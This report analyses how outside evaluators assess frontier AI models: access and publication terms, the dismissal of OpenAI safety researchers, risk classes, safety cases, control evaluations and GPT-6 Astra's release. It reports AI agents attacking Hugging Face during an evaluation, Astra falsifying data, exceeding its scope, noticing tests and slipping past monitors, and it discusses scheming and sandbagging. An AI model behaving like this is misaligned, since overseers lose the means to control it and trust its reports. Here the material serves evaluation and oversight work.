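Transluce accepted a stricter limit on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one of them but can't publish any results about them. These may be a developer's most capable models, and the public has no other way to examine them. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of its board, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it can approach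 the committee directly if that fails. If Transluce finds that an internal model is dangerous, it can tell the committee, but the committee would decide whether to tell anyone else.

These publication terms are better than some earlier ones. Before METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. CNA reports that after the summer exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

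### Arrangements at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do the same. The arrangement is meant to be ongoing, unlike METR's three-week visit in March. Charnock and colleagues regard that visit as a limited pilot because it involved one person and a narrow part of the company's internal activity.

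Anthropic promises in its policy to involve outside parties in its regular evaluations "as appropriate". Google uses the same phrase in its framework, and OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation "when available and feasible". Under all three documents, the company decides when the condition applies. METR's study of Google's internal models in spring 2026 doesn't commit Google to another.

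According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its pilots also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that Google and Anthropic had signed the same accord. An assessment could satisfy such a general promise even if the developer kept most of the four powers of choosing, paying and directing the evaluator and publishing the results.

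### The dispute over "employee-like" access

The November terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator or have the final say on much of what they examine.

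OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

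Both sides may be right about the facts, since the access seems deeper than what most evaluators had a year earlier but narrower than an employee's. The missing Slack messages could be important because they might include a worry that nobody had put in a formal report. But they also contain personal matters and business plans. OpenAI could let an evaluator search only the channels its safety teams use.

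The announcement followed a dispute over three employees OpenAI had dismissed around the beginning of October. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Their dismissal raised the question of what employees can safely tell an outside evaluator.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He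 denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and called the official reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

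OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the allegation concerned confidential information given to an outside safety organisation. In the same report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

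OpenAI has not made its evidence public, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an unwelcome critic. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR the following month, but the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Korbak wrote after the announcement that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

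The dismissals could weaken the November assessments even if OpenAI had good reason for them. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing exactly what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. It could also let an independent person review the evidence behind the three dismissals and state publicly whether that evidence supports the company's account.

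### More access, more dependence

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see more, but they also depend on it more. They may need its permission, equipment and explanations every day. In the summer exercise, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used stayed in the building. These precautions protect the developer's secrets, but escorts and activity logs also let it follow what the evaluators are investigating. A company that wanted to hide a problem could correct it, or move the relevant work, before the evaluators reached it.

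Legal risk gives even a well-meaning company a reason to limit what evaluators write down. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. An evaluator's frank report could therefore become evidence against the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who receive a legal demand for documents notify the developer, where the law allows, and seek confidential treatment for the documents. They also think that developers will have to accept much of this risk, since an assessment is meant to find out whether something is wrong.

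Better access can be worth the loss of freedom, but the public benefits only if it learns the results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the coding assistant has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, an evaluator working remotely would find it 40% of the time and could publish everything. An embedded evaluator would find it 80% of the time, but the developer's restrictions would keep 40% of such findings out of the public report without any sign of the omission. Neither evaluator raises false alarms.

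If the remote evaluator reports no flaw, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 38%. A clean public report from the embedded evaluator lowers it to about 34%. The developer, which sees the full report, can lower its own estimate to 17%. In this example, embedding the evaluator greatly helps the company repair its product but adds little to what the public knows.

The result changes if the evaluator can announce every redaction that affects its conclusions. The public could then learn almost as much from a report that lists no flaws and no such redactions as the developer learns from the full report. The right to disclose redactions, which Apollo and Transluce have and the summer evaluators lacked, may therefore matter more than several extra weeks on site. It is less useful for Transluce's work on internal models, because readers already know that its public report will leave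 out those results.

The past year's assessments also suggest that an evaluator can get more access without becoming more dependent on the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol remotely and still needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Apollo will see much more from inside the company and has better rights to explain what is missing. Developers and evaluators can negotiate access and publication separately, so giving an evaluator more access doesn't by itself justify a developer's control over the findings.

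Personal loyalty is harder to deal with in a contract. After four months in the same offices, evaluators may come to like the people whose work they are judging, or hope to work with them. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they have supervised, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before evaluators join a developer's competitors. Their proposal would protect the developer's secrets, but an evaluator could still hope for a job at that developer. The waiting period would need to cover those jobs too, which might make hiring even harder for small non-profits. An evaluation organisation could also rotate its staff and ask a colleague who has never worked at the developer to review the conclusions.

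### Government institutes as evaluators

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so they don't need developers' fees. They can also draw on national security experts who may be unable to share what they know with a private organisation. But they usually depend on developers for early access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

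The arrangement has produced useful results. In 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder remotely control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

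A developer and an institute can easily agree on flaws of this kind, since the developer wants to repair them and can announce that it has done so. Findings that might delay a launch are a harder test of independence. AISI's publication of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks suggests that a government institute can publish unwelcome results about a company that gives it access. Still, a developer could use access to put pressure on an institute, as Gujarat's factories could use fees to put pressure on auditors. It could respond to unwelcome results by giving the institute less time with the next model, or by withholding a version without refusals.

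Bank examiners are in a stronger position because the law gives them access to a bank's records. Institutes have more freedom with models whose weights are public, such as China's Kimi K3, since anyone can download and test them. But a government comparing a foreign model with domestic ones has an interest in the outcome, so outsiders should be able to repeat the tests. Ministers may also want to protect a domestic industry, cut an institute's budget or keep findings secret for national security reasons.

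Because institutes and non-profits face different pressures, each could check the other's work. For example, AISI could repeat a random fifth of METR's tests, as technicians did in the Gujarat back-checks, and METR could do the same for AISI's unclassified tests. The developer would have to preserve the exact checkpoint and settings the first team used, and let the second team choose which tests to repeat.

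## From test results to a decision to release, restrict or hold

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether to release, restrict or hold it. The evidence may include capability scores, a list of flaws and a report from an outside evaluator. In a 2023 proposal for regulation, Anderljung and colleagues suggested sorting models into four risk classes, each with its own response.

### Four classes of risk

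| Class | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new techniques that make the model more dangerous |
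| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also help someone defeat them | Check customers' identities, prohibit some uses, limit further training, monitor use closely and test how reliable these protections are |
| Severe risk | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release it. Protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

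A model could leave the uncertain class after a monitoring period, perhaps 12 months, if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared. The most serious class is for risks that the developer can't reduce with enough confidence, so two models with the same abilities could belong in different classes if one has better safeguards. If the coding assistant reached the hospital threshold, its developer might still sell the full version to security teams whose identity it had checked, and a restricted version to everyone else.

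Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger protections at each successive threshold. Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. Suppose a company accepts up to a 3% chance of severe harm from any one risk, and its model has five independent risks of 2% each. Each risk is within the limit, but the chance of at least one severe harm is nearly 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

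Other industries have ways to combine risks, and sometimes accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction in another. This is difficult for AI because the harms are so different. It is hard to say, for example, how many prevented cyberattacks would make up for a higher risk of a biological weapon.

### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its coding assistant exceeds the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. It has a test that raises a false alarm for 10% of the models below the threshold. If the test catches a share d of the models above it, the chance that the assistant is dangerous after a clean result is

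0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.9]

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would clear 60 dangerous models and 720 others. A cleared model would then have a 7.7% chance (60/780) of being dangerous. If the test caught 95% of the dangerous models instead, it would clear only ten of them, and the chance would fall to 1.4%.

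Whether 7.7% is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a dangerous assistant released without extra protection would do $1 billion of damage on average. Safeguards would cost $15 million and prevent 80% of the damage. Holding the assistant back until the developer fixed the problem would prevent all of it but cost $50 million in lost sales and delayed benefits. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, for damage of $1 billion and $10 billion.

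| Choice | 7.7% chance, $1 billion damage | 1.4% chance, $1 billion damage | 7.7% chance, $10 billion damage | 1.4% chance, $10 billion damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 77 | **14** | 769 | 137 |
| Release with safeguards | **30** | 18 | 169 | **42** |
| Hold | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 |

With the weaker test, the cheapest choice is to add safeguards if the possible damage is $1 billion and to hold the model if it is $10 billion. With the better test, the developer can release the model without safeguards if the possible damage is $1 billion and with safeguards if it is $10 billion. A more accurate test can therefore be worth a lot of money even when both tests give a clean result.

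A developer that pays for only part of the damage will choose differently. If it expects to pay a tenth of $10 billion in damage, it will act as if the damage were $1 billion. With the weaker test, it will release the model with safeguards, although holding it would be better for society.

The developer could also run a second test. If it were as accurate as the weaker test and its errors were independent, another clean result would lower the chance that the model has the dangerous capability from 7.7% to 2.7%. But a second test helps much less when the errors have a common cause, such as a poor harness or a model that deliberately underperforms on both tests.

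### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

For several years, developers justified releases mainly by arguing that their models couldn't do anything very dangerous. In January 2025 Transformer reported that this was getting harder to argue because models were starting to do well on the tests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that such arguments would fail over the next year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company deployed its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so he was roughly right in that field.

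A developer that can no longer claim its model lacks a dangerous capability has to show that its safeguards would prevent the harm. Testers then attack the safeguards as well as measuring the model's capabilities. In a *control evaluation*, they assume that the model itself is trying to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that assumes some of its tellers may be dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal.

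Developers can set out either argument in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the coding assistant's developer wants to show that criminals will rarely get dangerous help. In its tests, 5% of malicious requests get past the assistant's refusals, the filter misses 10% of those, and account monitoring misses 20% of the requests that get past both. If these failures are independent, 0.1% of malicious requests succeed (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20).

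But the same wording might get past both the assistant's refusals and the filter. If every request that got past the refusals also got past the filter, 1% would succeed, ten times as many. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how often both safeguards fail on the same request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

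Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies with well-understood hazards. It is less useful when risks are numerous or poorly defined, and it can't rule out a risk nobody has identified. A well-organised safety case might then make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

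*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the argument for three months. The company gave them some clarification of its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but they had no other contact with it.

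The argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacked at least one of them. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming.

The reviewers found problems with both. They objected that a person or system with access to an important process can cause severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

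These examples don't completely refute the argument. Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind was concerned with deliberate scheming. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm of $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. But the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a single harmful change. A scheming model with the right access might need to evade checks only once, which could take less skill than keeping up a long deception.

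The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in real use. The situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and Google DeepMind had not proved that the model performed as well as it could.

The safety case's scope was also unclear. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. An argument that holds for a model answering researchers' questions might fail for one that can change Android's code.

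Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. Some of the missing material, such as a full hazard analysis, was unnecessary if the safety case was only research. But if it informed the release, Google DeepMind relied on an argument with important gaps. A developer could prevent this uncertainty by stating which decision a safety case supports, who made the decision and what other evidence they considered.

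The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and said the shortcomings reflected the state of the field. They assumed their job was to show that the system was unsafe, to balance the developer's natural wish to show that it was safe. This approach makes a review good at finding weaknesses but less useful for judging how likely harm is.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restricted functions

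On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it concluded that the model had them. It released Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

The main evidence came from tests on real, well-protected software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal and basic research tools, and its experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found previously unknown flaws in the core of a protected operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

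Astra belongs in the class for severe risks with some safe uses, and OpenAI's response resembles the one suited to that class. In a test that involved demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved security teams, completed 92%. Organisations have to apply for access to Daybreak Blue, and individuals have to verify their identity. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

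OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Their decision drew on a safeguards report that is only partly public because some details could help attackers. Outsiders tested several of the conclusions, and OpenAI summarised the results in the system card.

| OpenAI's conclusion | What outsiders found | How far this confirms it |
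|---|---|---|
| Astra can attack well-protected systems by itself | Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest and made no successful attack on fully hardened targets | Confirms a large advance, but not success against the best-protected systems |
| Astra's safeguards are hard to bypass | Four private red-teaming companies found no method of bypassing them that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | Supports it, though OpenAI set the criteria |
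| Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | In one Apollo Research scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. AISI found that Astra still attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 simulated runs when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly | Supports it in one scenario, but serious misbehaviour remains |

Apollo had three days for its tests. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often remarked that it was being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra did so in about half of the samples. Awareness alone probably doesn't explain why Astra falsified data less often than Sol. If Astra were as prone to falsifying data as Sol but behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99% of the tests to produce the lower observed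 rate. However, this comparison covers only one kind of misconduct.

OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as its main protection against unauthorised actions, but this is the conclusion that outside tests support least. Monitoring is the second layer, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When asked to control written reasoning about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The monitors also work alongside the model instead of approving each action beforehand, so harm can occur before they step in.

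When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage company systems in secret, a specialised monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every successful attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not published that limit, so outsiders can't yet hold the company to it.

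### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report in September. AISI had seen related behaviour in the earlier Astra model, which makes the finding plausible but doesn't confirm it. Outside confirmation matters less here than it would for a favourable result, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a problem that delays its own product.

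OpenAI's reasons for treating the two models differently are harder to check. Its framework defines High and Critical by a model's capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its tendency to take unauthorised actions. If OpenAI published the rate of such actions it considers unacceptable, and the test it uses to measure that rate, outsiders could tell whether it held both models to the same standard.

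Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards in September 2026. It had concluded that the model reached its CB-1 threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. Anthropic therefore had to show that its safeguards would work for known weapons, while it still relied on the model's lack of ability for novel ones.

A mistake about CB-2 would be more dangerous, because a developer that wrongly decides a model has not reached a threshold may leave out protections the model needs. Wrongly deciding that a model has reached one leads to unnecessary protections. Anthropic drew both conclusions itself, and the negative one needs especially strong evidence.

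OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show how hard this evidence is to produce. To test for Critical ability, OpenAI used unpublished lab results, so the model could not have seen the answers. In one test, Astra had to rank how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. A version without refusals scored 0.45, well below the provisional threshold of 0.75. In another, Astra had to predict how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600.

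OpenAI says thresholds for several of these tests were difficult to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts on them. The tasks are also harmless substitutes for work that would be too dangerous to test directly. A low score is evidence against Critical ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the task resembles the dangerous work.

### Assessing before, during and after release

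Testing a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during its training or its use inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that this attack and the early results on Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

OpenAI made some changes immediately. It paused certain training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It paused the largest run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them as coding agents, with a period of restricted use before wider access.

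Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one, and that some researchers suspect many companies have no proper procedure for internal use. Yet companies often use their most advanced models themselves before anyone else can try them. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have rules for work that never leaves the building, and AI companies could use these as a template.

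Developers can start assessing risks even before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer might use results from past models to predict a planned model's dangerous abilities from its training data, methods and computing power. The developer could then change the plan before spending months on training. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before training.

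A model needs further assessment after release because users find new abilities and developers change the product. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and by the end of the month had added a section to its system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An agent that runs continuously has more chances to misuse a password than one that stops after a single task, so the original assessment may not cover it.

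Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at intervals and before every large update, giving people a way to report incidents, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. A developer loses that ability if it publishes the weights. It may also be unable to withdraw the model in practice if a hospital depends on it so heavily that switching it off would endanger patients. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advise against such uses unless there is a safe way to manage without the model.

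A safety case should also have an expiry date or a list of events that would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as awareness of its situation, also make it more useful. Google DeepMind could therefore be working to improve abilities that its safety case depended on the model not having.

### Who can enforce a "no"

The company that would profit from a release usually also decides whether to go ahead. Its board can overrule its executives, but the board needs to hear bad news from someone other than the people who want to launch. Under the terms of Transluce's assessment, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

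A company can also promise in advance to stop, though it can rewrite a voluntary promise that becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by a more careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. But the pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest when no company has a significant lead.

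Outside rules can impose four different duties, and a developer could meet some of them while still releasing a dangerous model:

- *To test.* Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice commit to evaluating their most advanced models. By itself, this duty does not determine what happens after a bad result.
- *To admit outsiders.* The Code and the voluntary White House Accord both provide for outside assessment.
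- *To publish or report.* California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to register. The EU Code asks companies to give their reasons for going ahead in a report on each model. Such rules help others to criticise a decision but don't necessarily let anyone stop it.
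- *To act.* The Code's signatories agree to hold back or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable.

The duty to act is weaker if the company decides what counts as acceptable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The Code's safety margin has to allow for weak tests, failed safeguards and later improvements in the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often omit such margins.

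Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and suggested two stronger arrangements. A public authority could investigate developers and punish those that broke the rules, or developers could be required to get a licence before deploying a frontier model. Punishment after the fact works badly when the harm is irreversible. Under licensing, the developer has to convince the regulator before deployment, but the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and a slow or overcautious one would delay useful products. The group recognised this danger and described designing a balanced system as a difficult challenge.

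### The objection that tests cannot justify a release

Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision. The tests cover only certain tasks, so they alone cannot support the developer's claim that a dangerous ability is absent altogether. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine consider not only product tests but also how the company designed the product, who checked the work and how the organisation responds to problems.

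The coding assistant example supports this objection. To bring the 20% chance of danger below one in 1,000 with a single clean result, the test would have to catch more than 99.6% of dangerous models. By the rule of three, evaluators could show this only by running the test on about 830 models known to be dangerous and catching every one. Nobody has nearly that many, and the next model may differ from all of them.

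A defender of testing can reply that developers don't have to rely on one test. They can combine different kinds of evidence, add safeguards, release the model to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Without testing, the chance of danger would stay at 20%, which doesn't justify a release either. Tests can also justify holding a model, since one confirmed dangerous ability can be enough.

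This reply is convincing when the possible harm is limited or reversible, because a developer can learn from a small release and correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for a model that could help cause a pandemic, because the harm from the first mistake might be irreversible. Clean test results should be only one condition for releasing such a model, alongside safeguards that outsiders have tried to break and a review of how the company works. Under the four-class scheme, a developer that can't meet those conditions should hold the model back.
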